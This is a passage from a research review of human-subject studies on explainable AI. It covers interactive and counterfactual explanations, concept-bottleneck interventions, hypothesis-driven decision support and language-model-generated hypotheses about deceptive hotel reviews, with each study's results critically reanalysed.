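Guo and colleagues also prove a result about the alien's opposite, an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how likely each answer is for every combination of features. The explanation adds nothing for this reasoner, because the software calculates it from the features and the prediction, which the reasoner already has. If the reasoner can see everything the model uses, even the prediction is redundant.

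Explanations therefore don't help people who know nothing about the task or people who know everything about it. Most people are in between, and may not use all the information in front of them. A radiologist might overlook a faint shadow on an X-ray but recognise it immediately once it is highlighted. The highlight makes a fact already in the image easier to find, which is how Guo and colleagues think explanations can help people with limited time and attention. This fits the 2022 theory, because the radiologist still needs to know what the shadow means.

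### Asking the model more questions

An interactive explanation lets a person ask g many questions instead of reading one answer. This can overcome some of the weaknesses of feature attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* shows that simply running the model on enough altered inputs will reveal whether it responds to a feature. With n random changes to one feature, the chance of detecting a response is, in the worst case,

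1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the largest change made to the feature, ε is the smallest response that matters, and L limits how steeply the model's output can rise or fall. If L is 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, the formula becomes 1 − 0.6ⁿ, and five tries give a 92% chance. A person could make that many with a slider. The number of tries needed grows very quickly when features have to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the paper estimates that a 90% chance takes about 20,000 runs, which only software could do.

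These runs would show whether the model responds to the watermark, but not that a watermark has nothing to do with disease, which people know from other sources. Even someone who had tried every possible input, and so knew g perfectly, could not tell which of the two imaginary worlds they were in.

Exploring g can still teach people about the task, because a trained model usually captures something true about f. A person who learned an 80% accurate model by heart could decide new cases alone with 80% accuracy, which may be far better than before. But they could not become more accurate than the model this way. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that people who see many cases over time can improve their knowledge of f and z, but only up to the limit set by g, unless they bring intuitions of their own.

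Readers can also use their intuition to find errors by asking how an edit changes a prediction. Suppose a reader changes "husband" to "wife" in a hotel review and the label flips. If the reader is sure that this change makes no difference to whether the stay was real, they can conclude that one of the two labels is wrong, though not which one. Neither prediction alone would have revealed the error. The flipped label from g is evidence of a mistake only because of what the reader already believed about the change.

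The second theorem leaves more room for exploration in the training phase, because the true labels people see there come from f. If "basketball" is highlighted in ten texts and the true labels show that the model was wrong on eight of them, even the alien begins to learn when to distrust the model. Learning this way takes more examples than the handful in the 2021 experiment.

### Adding what the model lacks

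Chen and colleagues recommend including information about f and z in explanations. They suggest, for instance, reporting that the model is right 90% of the time when a particular word is important. In the invented example, anyone, including the alien, could reach 84% if told that the classifier is right on only 30% of reviews with highlights inside quotation marks.

However, a developer who knew that figure could program the classifier to reverse those labels. The classifier would then score 84% on its own, so the person would add nothing. Error rates are more valuable to someone who has information the model lacks. For example, a doctor who is warned about the model can rely more on their own examination of the patient. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that a simple statement of a model's accuracy can be useful even if it contains little information about the case, because it can prompt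 people to use what they know privately.

Some explanations already contain information from outside g. The similar reviews in the 2018 experiment came with their true labels, so the second theorem does not apply to them. Researchers later also tried to supply reasons from outside the model.

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added people's judgements of relevance to a model's explanations. Participants decided whether a film review was positive or negative, with help from a BERT model that was right 85.2% of the time. LIME picked out the ten words that most influenced each prediction. Participants also indicated which words mattered for judging ten sample reviews. A second, much simpler model learned from these answers to predict which words people would consider relevant, and the interface greyed out the rest.

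In the first study, 118 people judged 20 reviews. For the two groups with selective explanations, the interface greyed out words based on their own answers. Accuracy did not improve significantly. People who had to name relevant words themselves came up with only 11 each on average, mostly positive ones, so the interface sometimes greyed out useful words such as "best". People who instead judged whether the model's highlighted words were relevant approved 52. The results were hard to generalise because everyone judged the same 20 reviews, and two of these caused a large share of the mistakes.

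The second study, with 161 people, used the majority view of participants who had marked highlighted words in the first. Half the participants judged randomly drawn reviews, and these are their results:

| | All highlights | Irrelevant words greyed out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 44.4% | 31.5% |

Both differences were statistically significant. For the other half, who judged the same 20 reviews as in the first study, greying out words again made no significant difference to either measure.

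Lai and colleagues chose the test reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them, which gave people far more errors to catch than usual. If people behaved the same way when the model was right 85.2% of the time, their accuracy would be about 88% with all the highlights and 91% with the selective ones, both better than the model. But the study had no group that worked without the model, and people are good at telling whether a film review is positive, so they might have done as well alone.

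The greying-out probably helped by removing misleading words. When the model was wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct label rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. The selective explanations drew on both g and the panel's knowledge of what praise and criticism sound like.

The researchers doubt that this would work if the panel knew little about the task, and suggest asking experts instead. A panel that did not know what fake hotel reviews look like might grey out the words that help identify them.

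## Whether interactivity itself helps, 2022 to 2026

The readers who did better with irrelevant words greyed out could not control which words were greyed out, so they had a better explanation but still a static one. This complicates comparisons of static and interactive explanations, because people who can probe a model usually also see more information about it.

Suppose one person deletes and restores words in a review to see how the invented three-word classifier responds, while another sees only the original review with its words in colour. The first person can see up to eight versions of the review with their labels, and the second sees one. If the first person then answers more questions about the classifier correctly, control may have helped by letting them test whatever puzzled them, or they may have learned more only because they saw up to seven more examples. A researcher could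 test which explanation is right by giving a third person a printed list of all eight versions with their labels.

In the experiments of 2019 and 2021, the interactive versions also gave people more information, and neither experiment had such a third group.

Control over an explanation could plausibly affect how well people learn from it. Some theories of education hold that people learn best by testing their own hypotheses. But working out what the controls do leaves people with less attention for the model.

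### Selecting, changing and conversing

*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviews 48 studies in which people used interactive explanations. It sorts the interactions into three kinds: selecting what to look at, changing something to see the effect, and conversing with the system. Someone reading a hotel review might ask to see only the words that count towards "deceptive" (selecting), delete "Chicago" (changing), or type "Why does 'Chicago' matter?" (conversing).

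On the whole, people in the studies found interactive explanations more useful and performed better with the model's help, but took longer. The results conflicted on whether interaction takes more mental effort and whether it makes people overconfident. Bertrand and colleagues also noted that learning had received too little study as a measure, which leaves a gap in the evidence on the training phase.

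The extra time matches the 2019 and 2021 results, but the better performance does not fit the large 2021 experiment, in which interactive explanations made people no more accurate. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), another survey, describes the findings on understanding as mixed. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, point out that most earlier studies either tested one interactive interface without a comparison group or compared an interactive interface with a static one, and that the interactive version often gave people more information. The better performance in Bertrand and colleagues' review is therefore not good evidence that control helps.

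### Insurance prices and loan decisions

In *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) tested exploration and extra information separately. Their 80 participants knew little about AI or insurance and had to advise Marianne, a fictional customer who wanted to understand her car insurance price. The interface had a card for each feature, such as the model of her car, showing how much that feature raised or lowered the price according to SHAP.

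Participants who could explore could sort the cards, for example so that the features Marianne could change came first. They could also open a card to see the price for other values of that feature. In one example, a price of €187.22 falls to €143.91 if the car is a Citroën Saxo and rises to €236.81 if it is a Mercedes.

Other participants got context: short texts that explained how the model arrives at a price and stated that gender plays no part in it. On each card, an insurance expert also explained why the feature can affect the price. A third group had both exploration and context, and a fourth had neither.

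| Version | Objective understanding (of 22) | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| Cards and exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| Cards and context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| Cards, exploration and context | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Exploration made people significantly more satisfied but did not improve their understanding. Context also made them more satisfied, and their understanding scores were 1.15 points higher on average, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

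People who could explore scored on average about half a point lower than people who could not, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Although the study was small, this result makes it unlikely that exploration raised scores by as much as one question out of 22.

However, the test may not have measured what people learn by exploring. Participants had to say, for example, whether a feature affected Marianne's price and in which direction, and they could consult the interface while answering. The cards in every version showed these facts, and knowing the price for a Mercedes would not have helped them answer. In the 2019 student-admission experiment, participants instead had to predict decisions about new or altered applicants, which the interactive interfaces had let them practise.

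Bove and colleagues suggest another reason why their results differ from those of 2019. People may expect so little openness from insurers that they are pleased with any insurer that reveals how its model works. This could explain why satisfaction rose, but not why understanding failed to improve.

The insurance expert's notes contained reasons that probing the model could not have revealed. The notes may have helped people understand the prices, but the study was too small to separate their effect from that of the other texts.

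Bove, Lesot and colleagues then directly tested how the amount of information affects users in *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (2023). They used counterfactual explanations, in which software finds a modified input for the user, usually the one with the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. For a rejected loan application, this might be the same application with a slightly higher income. In a study with 112 people, those who saw several such examples understood the explanations better and were more satisfied than those who saw only one.

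From a single example, an applicant might learn that a higher income would reverse the decision, but not whether a smaller loan would too. They could find out by trying different values with sliders, or from several examples without any sliders.

### Who controls the settings

Kölmel and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment to separate control from information. Their 64 participants were students in technical subjects, about half of them in computer science. Most knew something about AI but little or nothing about methods for explaining it.

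The participants studied an artificial classifier that used five features, A to E, to predict whether a sixth, F, was 0 or 1. In the data, A, B and C affected F. D and E were related to each other but did not affect F. The participants had 30 minutes to work out these relationships from ten cases, all with a prediction of 0. Whenever they clicked a button, the software produced ten altered versions of the case, all with a prediction of 1.

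The software looked for altered versions with the lowest cost:

cost = penalty + Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ⁰| / rangeᵢ

Here xᵢ⁰ is the original value of feature i, xᵢ is its new value, and rangeᵢ is the difference between the highest and lowest values the feature can take. The penalty is 0 if the prediction changes and 100 if it does not. The weight wᵢ sets how heavily a change to feature i counts.

Suppose the prediction changes if A rises from 40 to 60 or if B rises from 5 to 10. A ranges from 0 to 100 and B from 0 to 20. If both weights are 1, the weighted change is 20/100 = 0.20 for A and 5/20 = 0.25 for B, so the software selects the change to A. If the weight of A is 2, its weighted change is 0.40, so the software selects the change to B.

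The three groups differed in who set these weights. In the fixed group, all the weights stayed equal. In the random group, the software chose new settings at every click, and each feature had a 15% chance of being off limits. In the user-controlled group, participants set the weights with sliders and could put any feature off limits. Everyone could choose among the ten cases and request new counterfactuals as often as they liked.

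Afterwards, the participants said which features affected F, predicted F for new cases, and chose the change most likely to reverse a prediction.

| | Fixed | Random | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases selected plus counterfactual requests | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Seconds per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Objective understanding (of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
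| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Control over the settings changed how people explored. The user-controlled group was about twice as active as the fixed group. Its members also put features off limits more than twice as often as the software did in the random group, perhaps to simplify the problem. The random group spent the most time and requested the most counterfactuals per case. Kölmel and colleagues suspect these participants were looking for a logic behind the changing settings.

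None of this activity improved objective understanding, and satisfaction did not differ significantly either. The researchers had expected the random group to understand the classifier best, because it would see varied counterfactuals without operating the sliders. They had also expected user control to be the most demanding, and that group did report the most mental demand, along with significantly more frustration than either of the others.

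The sliders may have caused some of the frustration. The paper describes them in two incompatible ways. One passage states that a higher setting makes a feature less likely to change, but another states that the highest setting gives the feature a weight close to zero, which would make it more likely to change. If the first description is right, the sliders would be confusing, because lowering one makes a feature more likely to change until the lowest setting, which forbids any change.

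The fixed group reported the highest understanding, significantly higher than the user-controlled group. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that people with less information about a system may overestimate how well they understand it. The question may also have affected the groups differently, because it asked whether people understood how "the application's algorithm" worked, and the application with sliders had more to understand.

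### What 64 people can rule out

The user-controlled group scored 0.3 points lower on understanding than the fixed group. Each group had only 21 or 22 people, so the margin of error for that difference is about 0.9 points. User control could therefore have lowered scores by about 1.2 points, raised them by about 0.6, or had any effect in between.

This makes a large benefit unlikely. In 2019, people who used the interactive interfaces answered at least 1.5 more questions out of 12 correctly, or about 1.3 points out of 10 here, although the two tests were different. A gain of half a point is still possible, but it would have been hard to detect because participants already scored well on this simple classifier.

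Every group, even the fixed one, could choose cases and request new counterfactuals, so the experiment cannot show whether interactive explanations are better than static ones. It shows only that people did not benefit much from controlling how the software searched. Participants also could not enter their own values and see the prediction, which is the kind of exploration that Lai and colleagues had proposed in 2020.

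The groups also did not see exactly the same information. Participants who clicked more saw more counterfactuals, and the fixed group never saw what happened when a feature was off limits. The fairest comparison is between the random and user-controlled groups, because both could see this. Their scores differed by only about 0.2 points.

In this experiment, neither control nor variety made a detectable difference. The random group had more varied information than the fixed group but understood the classifier no better, so the result does not show that extra information caused the earlier gains.

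Like the unnamed attributes in 2019, the letters A to E kept participants from guessing based on knowledge of the world, but they also left participants with no intuitions about the task to test. Control may be most useful to someone who already has a hypothesis, such as a doctor who suspects that a model has overlooked a patient's age. Participants also did not use the classifier to make decisions, so the experiment provides no evidence about accuracy or overtrust.

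Kölmel and colleagues recommend telling people what they can learn from each control and suggesting informative changes to try. They also cite a more favourable result by Suffian and colleagues (2025), who found that people understood counterfactuals better when they could give feedback on them. But if the software uses the feedback to choose better counterfactuals, people again gain information as well as control.

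### Ranges instead of single points

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) varied the information in counterfactual explanations without giving people any control over it. In the study, 236 online workers estimated the prices of Dutch houses with a model's help. One group saw only the model's predictions, and another also saw SHAP attributions. The other two groups saw counterfactual explanations, which showed what would have to change for the model to predict a price €50,000 lower. One of these groups saw a single value for each changed feature, and the other saw a range.

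For example, a single-point explanation might be that the prediction would be €50,000 lower if the house had 90 square metres of living space instead of 120. A range might be 80 to 90 square metres.

The experiment had three parts. In the first, participants saw 20 houses with predictions and explanations, and estimated the true price of each. Only the group with ranges was significantly more accurate than the group without explanations. In the second, participants saw 20 more houses without predictions or explanations, and guessed both the true price and the model's prediction. The groups did not differ significantly on either.

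In the third part, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether to rely on the model or on their own estimate. People who had seen ranges relied on the model significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations, but only when they had all the information about the house. When three of the ten features were hidden, the groups did not differ.

A range may give people what they would otherwise have to find by probing, though Röber and colleagues did not test this. Someone who knows only that 90 square metres would lower the prediction by €50,000 cannot be sure that 85 would too. With a slider, they could try 85 and then 80, but with a range they would already know. If so, people with ranges benefited from the results of exploration without having to do it, much like the third person with the printed list.

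Several findings count against this interpretation, or at least limit it. Ranges did not do significantly better than single points, although Röber and colleagues call ranges superior. In the first part, the estimated benefit was about 0.16 standard deviations for ranges and 0.12 for single points, with one result just inside the threshold for significance and the other just outside it. In the second part, which showed houses without explanations, people who had been given ranges were no better at guessing the model's predictions, so any benefit did not carry over.

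Better price estimates are weak evidence of understanding. Participants tended to make larger errors on their own than when they relied on the model, so ranges could have improved their estimates just by leading them to follow it more closely. Participants relied on the model more in the third part, which is consistent with this.

The paper is also unclear about how the researchers constructed the counterfactuals. It first gives the target as €50,000 below the house's true price, and later as €50,000 below the predicted price. If the researchers used the true price, the explanations contained information that people could not get by probing the model, and that information could have helped them.

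### Correcting a model's intermediate steps

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied another kind of control in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. They used concept bottleneck models, which first estimate whether certain human-named concepts are present, such as "plaque" or "scale" in a picture of a skin condition, and then calculate a prediction from those estimates. A person who disagrees with an estimate can change it with a slider and see whether the prediction changes.

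The inventors of these models had shown that correcting wrong estimates could make the final predictions more accurate, but a program had made those corrections using the true values. Furby and colleagues wanted to know what would happen when people made the corrections.

In one study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten pictures showed melanoma or a harmless growth. The model classified 70% of these pictures correctly. The seven doctors who used the sliders at least once were correct in 78.6% of their diagnoses, compared with 78.0% for the five who never used them.

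Doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 82% of pictures when they left the concepts unchanged, but on only 66% when they changed them with the sliders. Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped doctors avoid trusting the model too much, because 66% is closer to the model's true accuracy. However, the doctors chose when to use the sliders, and may have done so mostly when a diagnosis already looked wrong. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy also does not show that doctors agreed with the model when it was right.

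In the second study, 104 people, none of them professional players, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The model's concepts included the player's card total and the dealer's first card. Half the participants had a model that suggested the best move in 99% of test cases, and the other half had one that did so in 81%. Some saw only the suggested move, others also saw the concepts, and the rest could both see and change the concepts.

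Of the 52 people who had sliders, 23 used them. On the roughly 60 moves where they used the sliders, they agreed with the model 87% of the time, compared with 77% on other moves. Furby and colleagues take agreement as a sign of trust and warn that interaction may lead to overtrust.

Agreement may have risen to 87% because the model's suggestions changed to match what players already wanted to do, rather than because players followed the model. The 87% counts a move as agreement if it matched the model's suggestion either before or after the player changed the concepts. Players agreed with the original suggestion 77% of the time whether or not they used the sliders, so the rise came from suggestions that had changed because of the player's own edits.

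In both studies, people's corrections usually made the concepts more accurate but did not improve the model's final predictions, except with the less accurate blackjack model. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models did not use the concepts the way people do. For example, a dermatologist can correctly identify scaling in a picture without knowing how much weight the model gives it.

In blackjack, players who saw the concepts chose the best move significantly more often than players who saw only a suggestion, according to a one-sided test. Adding sliders to change the concepts brought no significant further benefit. With the more accurate model, players who saw the concepts without sliders chose the best move 91% of the time, compared with 84% for players who used the sliders and 87% for players who had them but did not use them. Each group had only about 13 people, so these differences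 may be due to chance, but they give no sign that the sliders helped more than seeing the concepts alone.

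## Giving people reasons and rival hypotheses, 2023 to 2026

The sliders in the experiments on control let people change a case, a search or a concept, but people still had to work out for themselves why the model's patterns held. Other researchers tried to supply those reasons by building systems that show evidence for and against each possible answer, having language models write hypotheses about the data, or teaching people what a system had learned.

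A reason can be true of the world, true only of the model, or merely plausible. For example, "fake reviewers name the city because they know no specific places" is a claim about the world, while "the invented three-word classifier adds 0.9 for 'Chicago'" is a claim about the model. Checking these claims takes different evidence, and a fluent explanation may be true of neither the world nor the model.

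### Evidence instead of a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why, as most decision-support software does. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but never tells you what to do. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster.

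Miller calls the alternative "hypothesis-driven decision support". The software may narrow down the options, but it does not recommend one. The person picks an option to examine and sees the evidence for and against it. In Miller's example, a doctor has a picture of a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses, and the software marks three as likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the software lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then do the same for melanoma.

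This design follows research on how experts decide. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Software that only gives reasons for its own recommendation does little to help people find such evidence.

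*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), a working tool for skin-cancer pictures, uses a statistical measure called weight of evidence. For a finding e and a diagnosis h, the usual definition is

weight = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

Suppose scarring occurs in 30% of basal cell carcinomas and 10% of other lesions. Its weight is log 3, or about 1.1, which supports a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma. If itchiness occurs in 10% of these carcinomas and 20% of other lesions, its weight is log 0.5, or about −0.7, which counts against the diagnosis.

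These weights describe real lesions accurately only if the percentages come from a good record of diagnosed lesions. If the percentages are a classifier's own estimates, the weights describe the classifier, and a faulty classifier can produce faulty evidence on both sides. The screen would look the same in either case, so a doctor could tell the difference only by finding out where the numbers came from or by checking them against other patients.

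Early tests gave mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared hypothesis-driven support with recommendations, and with explanations that came without a recommendation. Overtrust scores averaged 73.9 with recommendations, 53.3 with hypothesis-driven support and 54.2 with explanations alone. Leaving out the recommendation therefore seems to have reduced overtrust, and showing evidence for each option made almost no further difference. However, people who saw recommendations were the least likely to reject correct advice.

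In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), hypothesis-driven support did not improve people's decisions, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence on each side. Miller had foreseen this risk. People who skim explanations may skim evidence too, and weighing several options takes more effort than reading one recommendation.

### Hypotheses about the model

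Miller points out that a doctor who uses such software makes two judgements, one about the patient's illness and one about whether the software's reasoning is sound. Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *What Did My AI Learn?*, studied the second kind. They describe how data scientists work out what a model has learned, in a process that *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) summarises in four stages:

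1. Collect cases and the model's outputs for them.
2. Organise them into groups or patterns, called schemas.
3. Form hypotheses about the model's behaviour.
4. Assess the hypotheses.

For example, a data scientist might collect 200 reviews with their predicted labels and notice that many of the misclassified reviews contain quotation marks. They hypothesise that the classifier treats quoted advertising as the reviewer's own praise. To test this, they write 20 new reviews, each with and without the quotation, and check whether the labels change. If they don't, the hypothesis needs revising. Cabrera and colleagues used their framework to design AIFinnity, a system for analysing models that work with images and text.

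An interface with sliders helps mainly with the last of the four stages. The student in 2021 who knew how the controls worked but not what to do with them may not have had a hypothesis to test.

Hypotheses about a model are comparatively easy to check because the data scientist can run it on as many new inputs as needed. But such a test cannot show whether guests who quote advertisements are usually genuine.

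### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether hypothesis-driven support changes how people decide, even if it does not change how often they are right. They recruited 320 people in the UK and analysed the answers of 290. Each participant saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. The sets contained misleading words. In an invented example, "Mars" and "Galaxy" might suggest astronomy but be included as chocolate bars.

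Participants judged ten training puzzles with feedback, then ten more without it. Four of the five groups had help from GPT-4, a language model. The researchers had generated its answers in advance and adjusted them so that 70% were right.

The researchers measured two things that accuracy mixes together. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell puzzles with the theme from puzzles without it. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the person needs before saying that the theme is there. Both depend on the hit rate H, which is the share of real themes the person accepts, and the false alarm rate F, which is the share of absent themes the person accepts:

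d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.8) is 0.84 and Z(0.2) is −0.84. Here are two invented people who each judge 50 puzzles with a theme and 50 without:

| | Real themes accepted | Absent themes accepted | Correct (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40 | 10 | 80 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Ben | 44 | 15 | 79 | 1.70 | −0.33 |

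Anna and Ben are about equally accurate and equally good at telling the puzzles apart, but Ben needs less evidence to say yes. If they were judging whether suspects matched a description, Ben would accuse 15 innocent people and Anna would accuse 10.

The next table shows how far each group's criterion differed from that of the control group, which had no help:

| Help | Difference in c |
|---|---|
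| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, without a recommendation | −0.09 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the last was not. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took the longest, 48.5 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

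In every group that saw a recommendation, people therefore accepted a theme on less evidence. The shift was largest in the group that also saw an explanation, and it remained when people could explore other interpretations. In the groups that saw a recommendation alone or a recommendation with an explanation, people's criterion for accepting a theme also fell between training and test. Benk and Miller conclude that accuracy can hide a bias that the interface introduces.

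Whether this shift did harm is less clear. At a criterion of zero, a person misses real themes as often as they accept absent ones. The control group's baseline was 1.16, so they missed real themes much more often. A shift of 0.34 would still leave people too cautious by this standard, so the recommendations may have corrected an existing bias. Extra caution may be right in a criminal investigation, where a false accusation is worse than a missed match, but it may not be in screening for a treatable disease.

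The experiment also does not show that exploring evidence is better than seeing a plain recommendation. The two groups' criteria differed by only 0.10, and the margin of error is probably slightly larger than that. Benk and Miller suggest that recommendations discouraged people from improving their own ability. Sensitivity did rise most among people who explored evidence without a recommendation, but it rose significantly in all five groups.

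They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were all laypeople, some of whom knew more about the task than others. Those who knew more had higher sensitivity but did not differ in their criterion. This result does not show whether a recommendation shifts a knowledgeable person's criterion as much as a novice's.

In these puzzles, people could compare GPT-4's reasons with what they knew about the words. Someone who sees that "Mars" fits two themes can discount it without knowing anything about GPT-4. In a discovery task, it is harder to notice when a reason is only plausible.

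### Hypotheses written by a language model

Lai and colleagues had thought in 2020 that software to propose reasons would be difficult to build. Four years later, one of them, Tan, and other researchers built some. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, call their method HypoGeniC. Applied to hotel reviews, it works like this:

1. A language model reads a few reviews with their true labels and writes hypotheses, such as that fake reviews use more superlatives.
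2. For each further labelled review, the program selects the hypotheses with the highest scores. The language model predicts the label with each of them separately.
3. The program compares the predictions with the true label and updates the scores.
4. If too many hypotheses fail on a review, the program sets the review aside. When it has ten such reviews, the language model writes new hypotheses to fit them.
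5. The program keeps the hypotheses with the highest scores, up to a limit of 3 or 20, and continues with the next review.

The language model itself does not change during this process. Only the list of hypotheses does.

Each hypothesis gets the score

accuracy + α √(log t / n)

where n is the number of reviews the program has tested it on, t is the number of reviews so far, and α sets how much the second term counts. That term is larger for hypotheses with few tests, which gives new ones a chance. Suppose α is 0.5 and t is 100. A hypothesis that was right on 40 of 50 reviews scores 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.95. A newer one that was right on 7 of 10 scores 0.70 + 0.34 = 1.04, so it ranks higher for now. If it keeps the same accuracy over 50 reviews, its score will drop to about 0.85.

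With 200 labelled reviews, the best result using hypotheses came from Claude 2.1, a language model from 2023. It classified 75.3% of test reviews correctly, compared with 51.0% when it saw only three labelled examples. Two smaller language models trained directly on the 200 reviews did better, with 84.0% and 88.7%. But on reviews from other websites and cities, their accuracy fell to 73.0% and 78.7%, while Claude 2.1 with hypotheses reached 74.7%. Patterns that take a sentence to state seem to apply better to reviews from a different city than patterns in single words.

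Some of the hypotheses matched earlier research, for example that fake reviews are more emotional. Others were new, including that genuine reviews are more likely to mention a special occasion such as a wedding, and that they give the purpose of the stay, such as a business trip or a vacation.

The 2020 tutorial's guidelines, by contrast, treated mention of a business trip as a sign of a fake review. Both ideas seem plausible, because a real guest has a reason for travelling and someone inventing a stay may make one up to sound convincing. To choose between them, a reader would have to count such mentions in reviews already known to be real or fake.

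HypoGeniC uses true labels, so its hypotheses can contain information about the world that an explanation of a classifier lacks. This makes them more than plausible, but they are still not reasons. "Genuine reviews mention weddings" is broader and easier to understand than a weight for the word "wedding", but it is still a surface pattern. A good hypothesis can also score badly if the language model applies it poorly. The method can propose a stereotype if the data seem to support it, which is why Zhou and colleagues recommend that people check the results.

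A newer system, ExperiGen, also tests whether its hypotheses are statistically significant, which helps to weed out patterns that arose by chance. According to *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), it found more valid hypotheses than HypoGeniC at every dataset size, partly because it avoids rediscovering the same ones. Hypotheses could also be judged by standards other than significance and accuracy, and *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats what makes a good hypothesis as an open question.

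### Whether the hypotheses help people

*Literature Meets Data* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extended HypoGeniC so that the language model also reads summaries of research papers. The model revises its hypotheses alternately to fit the papers and to fit the examples that earlier hypotheses got wrong. The researchers then tested whether the resulting hypotheses help people.

The researchers recruited 60 people online and randomly split them into two groups. Each person judged 14 texts, and one group could see three hypotheses while deciding. These were the three whose removal most reduced a language model's accuracy. People with hypotheses were right on 64.6% of hotel reviews, compared with 57.1% for those without. On a second task, distinguishing stories written by people from those written by GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 58.9% to 73.1%. Both gains were statistically significant (p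 = 0.04 and 0.01).

The gain on hotel reviews is close to the six points that guidelines added in the first experiment of 2020, so the machine-written hypotheses may be about as useful as a list that people compiled from research. The comparison is rough, though, because the earlier participants had to remember their guidelines. The 2024 study also had no group with human-written hypotheses or with plausible but false hypotheses, so some of the benefit may have come from having anything specific to look for.

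Participants said they had used at least one hypothesis in over 90% of their decisions, and all of them found the hypotheses helpful. These ratings are weak evidence that the hypotheses were true. In another part of the study, 30 people with graduate degrees in the social sciences rated hypotheses about fake reviews from three systems. Hypotheses from Liu and colleagues' method scored 4.21 out of 5 for plausibility, while those from NotebookLM, a Google product that worked only from research papers, scored 3.65. Yet two language models were less accurate on reviews from other cities when they used NotebookLM's hypotheses than when they used none. Plausibility ratings gave some indication of which system was better, but people still gave fairly high ratings to hypotheses that made predictions worse.

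A hypothesis can also stop being true. In the second task, people most often used the hypothesis that human writing is more conversational and AI writing more formal. That may have been true of GPT-4o-mini's stories in 2024 but not of a later model's. A user can find out only by testing it on new texts whose authors are known.

### Two reasons for "Chicago"

In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) took up the question in the 2020 paper's title. They trained linear classifiers on ten selections of the same 1,600 reviews and kept the 30 words that were strong clues in all ten. They then asked four language models what patterns of language might underlie these words.

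The models generated nine patterns in total. "Bathroom", "small" and "quiet" suggested that genuine reviews describe specific features that another guest could check. "Husband" and "vacation" suggested that fake reviews use family roles and staged stories to seem believable. "Chicago" suggested that fake reviews use prominent place and brand names. Qu and colleagues explain that fake reviewers reinforce a hotel's brand by giving its full name, including the city.

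Lai and colleagues had instead pointed to the writers' lack of knowledge. If the fake reviewers were advertising, they should have used the hotel's full name less often in negative reviews than in positive ones. If they lacked knowledge, they should have named the city equally often in both. Both reasons may be partly true, and the word's weight is consistent with either.

To check that the patterns were real, Qu and colleagues had the same language models classify the reviews with and without a list of them. All four models were more accurate with the list, by 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only Amazon's Nova Pro became clearly better at telling fake reviews from genuine ones. Without the list, GPT-5 mini caught 36% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6% of the genuine reviews. With it, the model caught 45% and wrongly flagged 9%. It had become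 more likely to call a review fake, but its sensitivity (d′) was almost unchanged, at 1.21 without the list and 1.19 with it. Sensitivity also hardly changed for the other two models.

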